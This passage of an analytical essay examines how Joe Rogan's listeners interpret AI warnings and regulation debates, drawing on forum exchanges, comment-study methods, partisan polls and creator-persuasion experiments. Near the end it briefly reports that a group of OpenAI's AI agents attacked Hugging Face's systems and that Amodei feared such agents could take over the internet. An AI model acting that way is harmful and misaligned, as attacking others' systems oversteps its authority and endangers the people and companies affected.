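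The comparison with banking is also incomplete. Congress passed Dodd-Frank because banks had helped cause a global financial crisis, so the law's drawbacks have to be weighed against the risk of another one. Andreessen told Rogan about the banks that never opened but said little about the crisis. He also described what start-ups would lose under AI rules but said little about the harm from an AI accident, which would mostly fall on people who own no shares in AI companies.

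### Regulation or particular regulators

These episodes encouraged listeners to distrust particular regulators more than regulation itself. Andreessen's theory of capture could apply to any government, but nearly everyone he blamed belonged to the Biden administration or was allied with it. He told Rogan he had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, and he thought Bill Clinton and Al Gore had handled the internet much better. He also said some regulations, such as those that keep water clean and food safe, were very important.

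In the same episode, both men spoke warmly about a regulator they trusted. Rogan called Trump's choice of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary a big step toward making the country healthier, and asked how Kennedy might deal with high-fructose corn syrup. He thought people should be free to buy whatever food they want but should know much more about what is in it and why. This argument for disclosure would work just as well for AI models.

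One of Rogan's doubts went beyond Biden. His remark about officials who can't balance the budget applies to almost any federal government, since both parties have run up large debts. This doubt may help explain his hope, which Scribner reported, that AI would one day take over government work. If it did, AI would be the control layer that Andreessen had warned him about.

Listeners may have drawn different conclusions about AI regulation, depending on which episodes they heard and how long they listened. Rogan attacked the moratorium in the first twenty minutes of an episode, whereas Andreessen made most of his case against AI regulation more than two hours into his own appearance. People who often stop partway through are more likely to have heard Rogan defend the states' right to make rules than to have heard Andreessen's case. Someone who heard both could consistently support a state law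 that makes AI companies report accidents and oppose a federal office that decides which models they may release.

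## What listeners wrote in comment sections and fan forums

Some listeners thought Andreessen's 2024 interview confirmed what they already believed about the government. Others thought he was a rich man complaining about the agencies that regulate his investments. Comments are useful for finding such interpretations in listeners' own words, but they are a poor guide to how many listeners share each one.

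The evidence from comments about Rogan's AI episodes is thin, consisting mainly of one exchange between two people about that interview. None of it comes from YouTube or r/JoeRogan, the show's Reddit forum, where far more people comment. It also includes no listener comments on Raskin and Harris, the Harris brothers or Yampolskiy, so it can't show whether listeners prefer warnings that blame companies to warnings that call for rules.

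### An argument about Andreessen

Forum users Loser Araysar and sakkath argue mostly about "debanking", the closing of people's bank accounts for political reasons. Andreessen had brought it up while attacking the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that protects the customers of banks and lenders. Their exchange is in *The Joe Rogan Experience (JRE)*, an undated thread on Fires of Heaven, a message board that grew out of an online gaming group.

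In one post, Loser Araysar writes that it is "already common knowledge in AI circles" that the Biden administration promoted regulatory capture of the industry. The post cites a written account of what Andreessen said about his meetings with officials, so it adds no independent evidence.

Loser Araysar's main argument is more general: Democrats have turned every federal agency against their political enemies, so it is unrealistic to expect an agency they created to be an exception. This is close to judging a claim by its political cues. The reasoning has some merit, since the behavior of other agencies is some evidence about this one. But it isn't based on anything the CFPB did, and someone reasoning this way would condemn a new AI agency before it had written any rules, at least if Democrats had set it up.

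sakkath keeps asking for evidence about the CFPB in particular, and cites a court filing as proof that it was trying to stop banks from debanking conservatives. In sakkath's view, Andreessen was lying because he resented the agency for shutting down a business he had invested in. The CFPB did end the lending of LendUp, a start-up that Andreessen's firm had backed, in 2021. That gives him a possible motive, but people with a grudge are sometimes right.

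The commenter sakkath wants a tough consumer regulator, despite apparently distrusting most powerful institutions. The same commenter wants to disband the FBI and the CIA, and suspects banks, governments and "globalists" of wanting to abolish cash so they can track what everybody spends.

The two agree that debanking happens and that governments would like to get rid of cash, but they disagree about whether companies are dangerous too. Loser Araysar argues that Facebook's planned digital currency gave Zuckerberg no power over anybody, because people were free not to use it, whereas the government uses force. A person who thinks this way might dismiss a warning that a few AI companies are becoming too powerful. Yampolskiy's complaint that the labs are experimenting on people who never agreed to it might persuade them more, because refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect you from an AI system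 that gets out of control.

The table sorts the exchange by type of reaction.

| Reaction | Who expresses it | About what |
|---|---|---|
| Blames companies | sakkath | Banks, payment companies and Facebook |
| Blames government | Loser Araysar; sakkath blames some agencies | Banking and cash; only Loser Araysar applies it to AI |
| Suspects the guest's motives | sakkath | Andreessen's attack on the CFPB |
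| Rejects regulation | Loser Araysar | Financial regulators, and by implication AI regulators |
| Wants regulation | sakkath | Protection for consumers and workers |
| Engages with the technical argument | Neither | |

Neither of them discusses whether AI is dangerous. Someone with sakkath's opinions would probably like rules that let customers sue AI companies, but might hate a license that gave security agencies a say in which models are released.

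Little is known about these two people, and what is known is a reason for caution. Loser Araysar refers to Australia as sakkath's country, so sakkath may not be able to vote in American elections. One of sakkath's longer posts received a single "like", which is too little to show which of them the rest of the forum agreed with.

### What brought people to the episode

In Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True?* (2024), a writer for the conservative blog recounts watching all of the same interview over a couple of days after being intrigued by a very short clip on X. The writer had never listened to Rogan before, mainly because the episodes are so long. The post with the clip said that Biden's officials wanted to control AI in a way similar to the Chinese Communist Party, and it included Andreessen's line about endorsing Trump.

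So this commenter saw the political cues before the argument. Many people who disliked the cues presumably scrolled past without playing the episode or commenting. Reactions to a famous episode therefore come partly from people attracted by a clip, who may differ from weekly listeners.

Andreessen's return in 2026 got a less friendly reception from a site that covers Rogan's own sport. Calfkicker's *Billionaire AI Investor Struggles To Name Any Benefits Of AI* stresses that he called the camera network Flock "one of our companies", and complains that he took nearly two hours to get to AI. The headline is unfair, because the article lists benefits he named, including medical advice at four in the morning and coaching for Brazilian jiu-jitsu. A reader who saw only the headline would suspect his motives, much as sakkath did. But the article shows only what an editor expected to interest fight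 fans, who may have disagreed with it.

A listener posted *joe rogan on ai safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI risk. Rogan's attack on the state-law moratorium had surprised the listener, who remembered the 2024 interview and had thought Rogan agreed with Andreessen. Nobody replied to the post. People who compare episodes months apart are probably unusually interested in AI policy.

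Fans also react at greater length on the podcast *Joe Rogan Experience Review*, where the hosts discuss recent episodes, pick their favorite moments and rate what they heard. Joe Rogan Experience Review (2026) recommended Rogan's conversation with Aravind Srinivas, who founded the AI company Perplexity, as one of the most thought-provoking on AI in recent memory. The same description is just as enthusiastic about the part on ancient Hindu texts and lost civilizations.

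That description is an advertisement, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence of how listeners react. But it suggests a reaction missing from the six types in the table, which is to find AI fascinating in the way a lost city is. Srinivas runs an AI company, and the description doesn't portray him as a villain or mention rules. Some listeners may hear Yampolskiy the same way, enjoying a few hours of fright and never connecting the episode with anything a politician might do.

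Comments under press coverage are a poor substitute for comments from listeners. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*, an article about the Yampolskiy interview, drew 151 comments. Gizmodo is a technology site, and its readers can argue about Yampolskiy's views without having heard the show, including his claim that people could no more control a superintelligence than squirrels can control people.

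Podcast reviews cover the whole show, so they can't be matched to an episode about AI. By April 2025, people were also writing them partly to take sides in politics. The Apple Podcasts page for *The Joe Rogan Experience* that month had extravagant praise next to insults aimed at conservatives. One fan was delighted by the hostile reviews and attributed them to liberals' anger that Kamala Harris had lost.

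### Critics who used to be fans

Places where people discuss Rogan also attract his critics, who can be hard to tell from his fans. In *Partisan podcasters*, Bozzi (2026) describes a network of YouTube channels that attack Rogan and the comedians around him, and calls it the "Rogan-Hatersphere". Most of these channels turned to the subject between 2022 and 2024. Some probably did it for easy views, but many of their creators seem to be disappointed fans whose first mentions of Rogan were neutral or kind.

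Their complaints are largely about comedy. They think Rogan's friends have become lazy and self-important, succeeded too easily, and contradict themselves about free speech. But Bozzi also finds anger at Rogan's political turn and at his closeness to Trump and right-wing technology billionaires. Kyle Kulinski, a left-wing populist with more than two million subscribers, was a guest on the show seven times and once made videos praising Rogan's support for Sanders and gay marriage. He has since turned heavily against Rogan.

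The most elaborate attack is a trilogy by a channel called Elephant Graveyard. Its third part, a 90-minute video with more than three million views, portrays Rogan as a puppet of billionaires who want to replace society's institutions with authoritarian rule, with the investor Peter Thiel among their "techno-wizards". This populist framing puts Rogan on the side of the elite. A former fan who sees him this way could share Rogan's fear of what a few companies might do with AI and still dismiss the warning from him, particularly if Andreessen was a recent guest.

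Bozzi's paper on the people who make these videos isn't about AI, but it shows that a hostile comment about Rogan may come from someone who knows the show very well. A researcher who discarded hostile comments as the work of outsiders would lose some of the best-informed listeners. The videos' millions of views don't measure how many listeners are disillusioned, since some viewers never liked Rogan and others like both him and the jokes about him.

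### How to count comments

*Echoes of Emotion* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of what a systematic study involves. The researchers chose 40 openly partisan YouTube channels, half Democratic and half Republican, and sampled 373 videos from the last months of the 2024 campaign and the weeks after it. The videos had 795,356 comments, of which 371,124 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, bots, comments in other languages and comments made only of emojis.

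An algorithm then sorted the comments into eight topics by finding words that tend to appear together, and the researchers read examples and named each topic. They concluded that 56.4% of the discussion was about the candidates' personalities rather than policy. That figure is too high because it includes a topic about voting and who would win, which alone accounts for 17.2%. The topics also overlap a good deal, with "Trump" among the typical words of six of the eight.

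This method would work badly for studying how listeners read AI warnings. For example, the invented comments "the government should control these companies" and "these companies want the government to control AI" share nearly all their important words, so the algorithm would probably put them in the same topic, even though the first asks for regulation and the second is suspicious of it.

The study's slower method is worth copying. For each video, two people independently read a random sample of 50 comments and rated how hostile and partisan the discussion was, and their ratings matched almost perfectly. About half the videos on each side had highly polarized comments, but the commenters seldom disagreed much with one another. Opinion was divided under 17.2% of the Democratic videos and only 3.9% of the Republican ones. If Rogan's episodes are similar, the comments under an interview will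 come mostly from people who already like the host or the guest, and will make any guest look more popular than he is.

Zeng and colleagues also found that comments on humorous or sarcastic videos were at least as polarized as comments on angry ones. That would complicate any comparison between Rogan's episodes. If people wrote nastier comments about AI under his conversation with the comedian Tim Dillon than under the one with Yampolskiy, the humor might be the reason.

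The researchers warn that their results describe active commenters, who differ systematically from other viewers. They couldn't include deleted comments, and they don't know which way that biased the results. Many people also listen to Rogan's show in a car or at work, where they are unlikely to comment.

It isn't clear whether anyone has systematically studied the comments on Rogan's AI episodes. Such a study would have to sample at random, because YouTube usually puts popular comments near the top, where they collect more likes and can stay for years. Fifty comments per episode would be too few, because the margin of error on a percentage would be about 14 points and a reaction shared by one commenter in twenty would turn up only two or three times. With 400 comments, the margin would fall to about 5 points. The people labeling the comments should be able to give a comment more than one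 label, since commenters like sakkath blame companies and government at once.

Comments have an advantage over most surveys of this audience because the same account can appear under several episodes over the years. A researcher could look for people who commented on both the 2023 episode with Raskin and Harris and the 2024 episode with Andreessen. If those who cheered Andreessen's attack on regulators had also cheered the earlier call to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, they probably disliked officials having the power to refuse permission, and might accept other kinds of rules.

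## What Republicans, Democrats and independents tell pollsters about AI

National polls show how common an opinion is much better than comments do, and in 2026 several found that majorities in both parties wanted more regulation of AI. But pollsters publish their results by party, age and sex, not by podcast, so applying them to Rogan's audience means assuming that Republicans who listen to him think much like Republicans who don't.

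Pollsters also ask about different things. Someone who fears AI, wants strict limits and expects the present government to handle them badly would look like a supporter of regulation in one poll and an opponent of government in another. Separating worry about AI, support for regulation and trust in government helps because the parties have moved differently on each.

### Worry about AI

Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (questionnaire in Pew Research Center, 2026). The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited. The figures for all adults and for people under 30 come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the party figures come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned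 about AI in daily life* (2025). The 2021 figure for Republicans is approximate, based on the gap of about 15 points that Tech Brew (2025) reported.

| | All adults | Under 30 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | About 46% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | Not given | Not given |

Worry rose by a similar amount in both parties between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out and many people first tried a chatbot. Then it fell among Republicans and kept rising among Democrats until the two parties were level. Republicans' worry may have fallen because Trump returned to office and promoted AI, but these figures don't show whether the fall began before or after the election.

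Among all adults, worry about AI has hardly changed since 2023 because changes among different groups canceled out. It rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among the young is relevant to Rogan's audience, but his median listener is about 35, and worry among people aged 30 to 49 rose only from 48% to 51%.

Other polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats are now the more worried party. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October that 46% of Democrats, 39% of independents and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. A spring Axios Harris poll, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt their careers and pay. The gap was wider,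 at 76% to 54%, in a late September poll about the speed of AI development, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). These polls asked different questions from Pew's, so their results can't extend its series.

Sex makes as much difference as party. In Navigator's poll, 34% of men were more anxious and 35% were more hopeful, compared with 45% and 21% of women. Fathers leaned hopeful, by 37% to 29%. Many of Rogan's listeners are men in their thirties, so they may be less worried about AI than their party affiliations would suggest.

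None of these results quite measures worry about losing control of AI. Pew asks about daily life, where AI mostly means chatbots and other familiar products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten people first think of chatbots when they think of AI, while only about one in ten think of robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. A person who likes using a chatbot but fears what a much more capable system might do could reasonably tell Pew that they are equally excited and concerned. The 37% of adults who gave that answer in June 2026 may therefore include people who are very afraid.

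Navigator asked people to pick their two biggest concerns, and 44% picked safety and security. That option covered scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% includes both people worried about scams and people worried about extinction. Labow's poll comes closest to measuring concern about loss of control. In it, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Republicans and Democrats may therefore disagree less about that danger than about AI in general.

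### Wanting more regulation

Republicans and Democrats differ on AI regulation, but less than a listener to Andreessen might expect. In February and March 2026, 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In June and July the share was 68%, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with Republicans rising from 53% to 58% and Democrats from 77% to 80%. The overall increase was small enough to be due to chance, even though 1,241 people answered both surveys.

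Other pollsters asked about specific policy choices. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll on formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The poll was done by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger rules. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters whether to put protecting the public ahead of innovation, and whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. The table lists these results with Navigator's from October and Annenberg's from the summer.

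| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Support government review before release (AI Policy Institute) | 76% | Not given | 64% |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| US should coordinate with other countries (Fox News) | About 60% | 50% | About 40% |

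Surprisingly, nearly two thirds of Republicans supported a review that a company must pass before it can release a model. Such a review is close to a license, the kind of rule that gives officials the most power and that Andreessen warned Rogan about. But the pollsters asked about a "formal review process", which sounds milder than a license, and didn't mention that officials might refuse permission for political reasons.

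Coordination with other countries is the only proposal in the table that divides the parties, with about six in ten Democrats on one side and about six in ten Republicans on the other. Raskin and Harris proposed such coordination to Rogan's listeners in 2023. If that put off Republicans in the audience, they may have objected to the international part and could still have accepted American rules.

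Republicans also care more than Democrats about winning the AI race, which Raskin and Harris wanted to slow. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. The survey is harder to apply to Rogan's audience, because 50% of men agreed but only 26% of people under 30 did. Without separate results for young men, it's hard to guess which group his younger listeners resemble.

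Rogan defended state regulation when he attacked the moratorium, but the majority that supports regulating AI may not want the states to do it. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. The same share of Republicans and Democrats chose the states. People who want Congress to lead could still agree with Rogan, because they may also think states should be free to act if Congress doesn't.

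Polls differ on whether a majority thinks there is too little regulation of AI, and on how large that majority is. In June 2026, Columbia Gorge News reported a poll of 2,585 registered voters in which only 45% thought there was too little, 23 points below Annenberg's summer figure. In the same poll, 23% thought the amount was about right, 13% thought there was too much, and 19% gave no opinion, compared with about 1% in Annenberg's survey. Among people with an opinion, 56% in the June poll and 69% in Annenberg's thought there was too little regulation. Undecided people therefore explain less than half of the difference, and the wording and the samples presumably account for the rest. In both polls, far more people wanted more regulation than wanted less.

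Some of these polls also leave out part of Rogan's audience. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, for instance, found that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI. But according to Pew Research Center's *Unconventional Right* (2026), only 55% of the Unconventional Right, the group that most resembles Rogan, voted in 2024. A poll of likely voters would miss many of the rest, who may care less about AI policy than those who vote.

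Most Republicans say they want more regulation of AI. This counts against the simplest version of the claim about Rogan's listeners, that a Republican-leaning audience dislikes regulation because it is a Democratic idea. However, the poll questions don't link regulation to a senator, a president or a named agency, as a guest on the show might, and people may feel differently once they know who is behind a proposal.

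### Trusting the regulator

Trust has changed much more with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024, under Biden, with answers from February 2026, under Trump. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government or in AI companies. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.

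| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. The row about government fits this well, since Republicans were the more doubtful party under Biden and Democrats are under Trump.

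The row about companies allows a rough check. If the change of president in January 2025 were the only cause, doubt about companies should have stayed about the same. Among Democrats, doubt about the government rose by 20 points and doubt about companies by only 6, so most of the change was specific to the government. Among Republicans, doubt about the government fell by 9 points and doubt about companies by 7. Republicans may have become more comfortable with AI in general, as the fall in their worry also suggests.

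The check is imperfect because some prominent technology investors had backed Trump, and people who saw AI companies as his allies might have changed their opinions of him and the companies together. In that case, even the shift in opinion about the companies would partly reflect views of the White House.

Democrats may also have been judging policy instead of party. A person who wants strict rules has good reason to doubt that a president who wants faster AI development will regulate it effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the US, while about a third of Republicans trusted the EU and 54% trusted the US. This result fits either explanation. The EU is more popular with American liberals than with conservatives, but it had also passed a broad AI law, so Democrats could have preferred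 it for that reason.

To separate the effects of party and policy, Pew would need to ask the question under a Democratic president who opposed AI rules or a Republican who wanted them. Until then, the views of Republicans who have cooled on Trump could offer some evidence. Approval of Trump among the Unconventional Right fell from 78% just after he took office to 53% in April 2026. If confidence in AI regulation follows opinions of the president, it should be lower in this group than among Republicans who still approve of him. Rogan's break with Trump makes this comparison especially useful for understanding his audience, but Pew's published AI results don't report these groups separately.

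Changes in the White House explain only part of the distrust. Most Democrats (54%) doubted that the government could regulate AI well when Biden was president, and most Republicans (61%) doubted it under Trump. So a Rogan listener who distrusts the government on AI is not unusual, even if he voted for Trump. To support the claim that the audience is unusually distrustful, a survey would have to find that clearly more than 61% of Rogan's Republican listeners have these doubts.

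Most people still seem to want AI regulated even when they strongly distrust officials. In August 2023, when Biden's officials would have been the regulators, Governing reported a Pew finding that 39% of Republicans feared the government would go too far in regulating AI. Andreessen's story about Biden's officials would probably have appealed to that large minority. But even then, more Americans feared that regulation wouldn't go far enough. By the summer of 2026, only 9% of Republicans in Annenberg's survey thought the government had done too much. The two results can't be compared directly, because Pew asked about what the government might do and Annenberg asked about what it had done. Still, the drop is what you would expect if many Republicans had feared Biden's regulators more than regulation itself.

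Some people prefer a regulator from outside both government and the AI industry. When Navigator let people choose up to three possible regulators from a list, 48% chose independent experts of this kind, 33% chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% chose AI companies. Another 17% trusted none of those listed.

Experts were the most popular choice, which complicates the idea that the word "experts" makes a warning less convincing to distrustful people. But the question described them favorably, as independent. Yampolskiy, a university professor, fits that description better than an official does, though the word "expert" may make some of Rogan's listeners think of the health authorities. Navigator's summary doesn't break down the answers to this question by party.

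Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. A listener who rejects a Democratic AI bill may therefore have no more faith in a Republican one.

### An estimate for Rogan's listeners

Without a direct poll, the best available method is to combine party opinions with the party makeup of the audience. Edison's 2024 figures for weekly listeners were 32% Republican, 27% Democratic and 35% independent or something else. Navigator found that 61%, 74% and 56% of these groups wanted more regulation. Multiplying each group's share of the audience by its support gives:

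(0.32 × 61) + (0.27 × 74) + (0.35 × 56) = 59.1

The three shares add up to only 94% because some listeners didn't name a party. Dividing 59.1 by 0.94 to exclude them gives an estimate that about 63% of Rogan's weekly listeners want more regulation of AI, slightly fewer than the 66% of all adults in Navigator's poll.

The result hardly changes with other figures:

| Audience | Source of opinions | Estimated share |
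|---|---|---|
| Edison's weekly listeners | Navigator, "more regulation" | 63% |
| Morning Consult's avid fans | Navigator, "more regulation" | 62% |
| Edison's weekly listeners | Annenberg, "too little" regulation | 65% |

This makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Navigator's three party figures all lie between 56% and 74%, so any mixture of them must too. An audience made up entirely of Republicans would come out at 61%, and the method would give nearly the same answer for Rogan's show as for a gardening podcast. It shows that the audience's party mix matters very little, but it can't detect any difference between Republicans who listen to Rogan and those who don't, and the claim about his audience depends on that difference.

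For the true figure to fall below half, Rogan's listeners would have to be about 13 points less supportive of regulation than other people with the same party affiliation. That is possible, since Miljanich and Lall found a 14-point gap on voting between his listeners and Republicans overall. A gap on voting doesn't imply one on AI, but it shows that party averages can be that far off for this audience.

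It is unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low. Young adults might push the true figure up, because 74% of people under 30 in Annenberg's summer survey thought government had done too little. But only 64% of those aged 30 to 49, a group that includes the median listener, agreed, the lowest share of any age group.

The audience is mostly men, which probably lowers the figure at least a little. Navigator's summary doesn't break down opinions of regulation by sex, but its figures on anxiety show that the choice of weights can change the estimate. Weighting the audience by party suggests that 39% of listeners are more anxious than hopeful about AI. Weighting it by sex, with men as 80% of listeners, gives 36%. Neither estimate accounts for both party and sex, which would require separate figures for Republican men, Democratic women and so on.

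Listeners may also be more suspicious of rules in general. In its profile of British listeners, YouGov found that 55% thought drug laws do more harm than drugs, compared with 36% of men and 27% of women. Someone who thinks this might expect the same of AI laws. But a person could easily want fewer drug laws and more AI laws, because drug laws mostly restrict individuals and AI laws would mostly restrict large companies.

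Listeners who mainly distrust companies would want more regulation than the estimate suggests, and those who mainly distrust officials would want less. The party polls can't show which group is larger.

The surveys are also two years apart. Edison asked about party before the 2024 election, and Navigator asked about AI in October 2026, after Rogan had spent much of the year criticizing Trump. Republicans may have left the show between the two surveys, or independents may have joined it, but changing the party mix barely changes the answer. It would be a bigger problem if Rogan's warnings about AI had changed listeners' opinions during those two years, because party averages mostly wouldn't reflect that either.

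### Who refuses to answer

Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Rogan gave another reason to be cautious about polls. He said that people with families, friends and hobbies don't sit around answering them, so polls collect the opinions of people stupid enough to take part (Political Wire, *Another Bonus Quote of the Day*, 2026). The insult is unfair, but he has a point about the method, because polls can miss an opinion if the people who hold it tend to refuse.

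Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting. If too few young men answer, they count each one who did a bit more heavily. That works if the young men who answered think like those who didn't, but not if the missing ones are more distrustful, because the pollster has none of their answers to weight.

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose that half of Rogan's listeners are very distrustful, and that 50% of that half want more regulation, compared with 76% of the other half. The true figure for the whole audience is 63%, but a poll will find about 67% if the distrustful half are only half as likely to answer. An error of 4 points wouldn't turn a minority into a large majority, but it could hide most of a modest difference between listeners and other people. A direct poll of listeners would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one if many share Rogan's opinion of pollsters.

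### The missing poll

No published poll appears to break down opinions of AI by whether people listen to Rogan, or even to podcasts. Miljanich and Lall's results for Rogan's audience come closest, but they are about democracy, not AI.

Sample size is one obstacle. If a tenth of adults listen to Rogan, Annenberg's summer survey would have included about 130 listeners, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Dividing them by party would leave groups too small to say much about.

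Pew may be able to get better data on Rogan's audience without asking new questions. Its February 2026 survey about AI drew on the same panel as its March 2025 survey about news sources, so it could link the two sets of answers. If half of the AI survey's 5,119 respondents had also answered the news survey, and 12% of those got news from Rogan, Pew would have about 300 people in his news audience, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points, or a little more after weighting. They would be the more political part of his audience, but Pew could compare them with other Republicans and Democrats of the same age and sex.

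Some of them may also have answered Pew's 2024 question about AI regulation. If so, Pew could check whether Republicans who get news from Rogan became more confident in the government when Trump took over, as other Republicans did, or stayed as doubtful as they were under Biden.

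## Whether hosts and party leaders change opinions of AI

An experiment can separate persuasion from sorting because researchers randomly assign what people hear. The UFC study approximated this by using the timing of fights. In 2024 another team went further by paying people to follow online creators they hadn't chosen.

### Paying people to follow creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August 2024 the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups and recommended that most of them follow five new creators until late December. One group got creators who mostly covered subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities but occasionally included a progressive message, for example about the cost of health care. Another got progressive creators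 who talked about politics most of the time. A comparison group got creators who had avoided politics before the study began.

| | Mostly apolitical | Mostly political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos per creator during the study | 118 | 192 | 120 |
| Share touching on politics | 20% | 77% | 10% |
| Political videos per creator (rough calculation) | 23 | 148 | 12 |

Recommendations alone only modestly changed what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could also win $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about their five creators. The questions avoided politics, so the quiz itself could not convey a political message. These participants watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, and each group started with roughly 360 people.

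Shortly before the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than the comparison group. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. In January, when participants could direct donations, following these creators shifted their choices toward liberal causes by about 10 percentage points. Followers of the mostly political creators also became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris. Neither kind of progressive creator made people more likely to vote or protest.

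The comparison group moved to the right, which accounts for part of the gap. Chmel and colleagues think these participants spent more time on social media while right-wing posts were doing well there. The same could happen to someone who opens YouTube to hear Rogan talk about fighting and stays for whatever the site recommends next, so some of what looks like a host's influence may come from the platform.

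The mostly apolitical creators had about the same overall effect on policy views as the political ones but made about a sixth as many political videos, so each of those videos seems to have had a much larger effect. Gizmodo's *‘Non-Political’ Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audience’s Politics, Study Finds* puts their influence at about three times that of partisan creators, but this can't be true of the total effects, which were nearly equal.

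The researchers attribute the effect to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed. Texts and emails with similar progressive messages generally had smaller effects.

Diminishing returns could also explain the result. The first few political videos may persuade viewers most, and the next hundred may add very little, whoever makes them. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to have the same creators make different amounts of political content. The two groups of creators also differed in other ways. For instance, a nonprofit program helped the mostly apolitical creators produce fact-checked policy videos, but only some of the political creators had that help.

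Rogan mixes subjects much as the mostly apolitical creators do, and the paper names him as a host who may gain trust by bringing up politics only occasionally. His regular listeners have also had years to grow attached to him, so he might have more influence over them than a stranger has over people paid to watch. But many of them already share his opinions, so he has less to change. The typical video in the study lasted about a minute, the messages were all progressive, and none of the main topics was AI.

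Other research, cited by Chmel and colleagues, suggests limits to this kind of influence. In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026) ran a month-long experiment with college students and found no change in attitudes, though a month may be too short for trust to build up. Kim and York studied Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began, and found that the influencers' most loyal followers disengaged. Rogan's listeners are used to some politics, but a sudden campaign for AI licenses might drive some of them away.

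### The sponsor and the wording

A pollster could test a party leader's influence on AI opinions by describing the same AI rule to everybody, such as one requiring companies to test their models before release, and changing only the name of its sponsor. A random quarter of the sample would hear that Trump proposed it, a quarter that Sanders did, a quarter that Rogan did, and the rest would hear no name. If Republicans liked the rule less with Sanders's name on it, the difference would be the effect of a political cue.

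Testing the Rogan version on his own audience would be expensive. If a tenth of adults listen to him, a pollster who wanted 300 listeners for each of the four versions would need to survey about 12,000 people. Until somebody publishes an experiment like this with results by party, we can only guess how much Republican support for AI rules would remain if a Democrat sponsored them.

The effect of wording is easier to see, because pollsters have asked about AI regulation in different ways. In March 2026, 61% of likely voters told Rasmussen Reports that the government needs to regulate AI. The same month, RMG Research (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between limited regulation and "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China" to take the lead. In that poll, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulations, and 23% weren't sure.

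Mentioning China probably explains some of the difference, but the word "strict" might too. A later poll makes the mention of China look less important. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that in September 73% of adults thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. That question also involved competition with other countries, but its safety option didn't mention government. People seem quite willing to give up some of a lead for safety but more doubtful that strict rules are the way to achieve it, although opinion may also have changed in the six months between the polls.

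### Trump's "hoax" posts

By September 2026, some of the most prominent warnings about AI were coming from inside the AI companies. Lange reports that after a researcher, presumably Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, a scientist still there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman backed the call that weekend. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

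Trump answered on Monday, September 14. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes posts in which he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He said only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he thought at least some AI companies needed watching.

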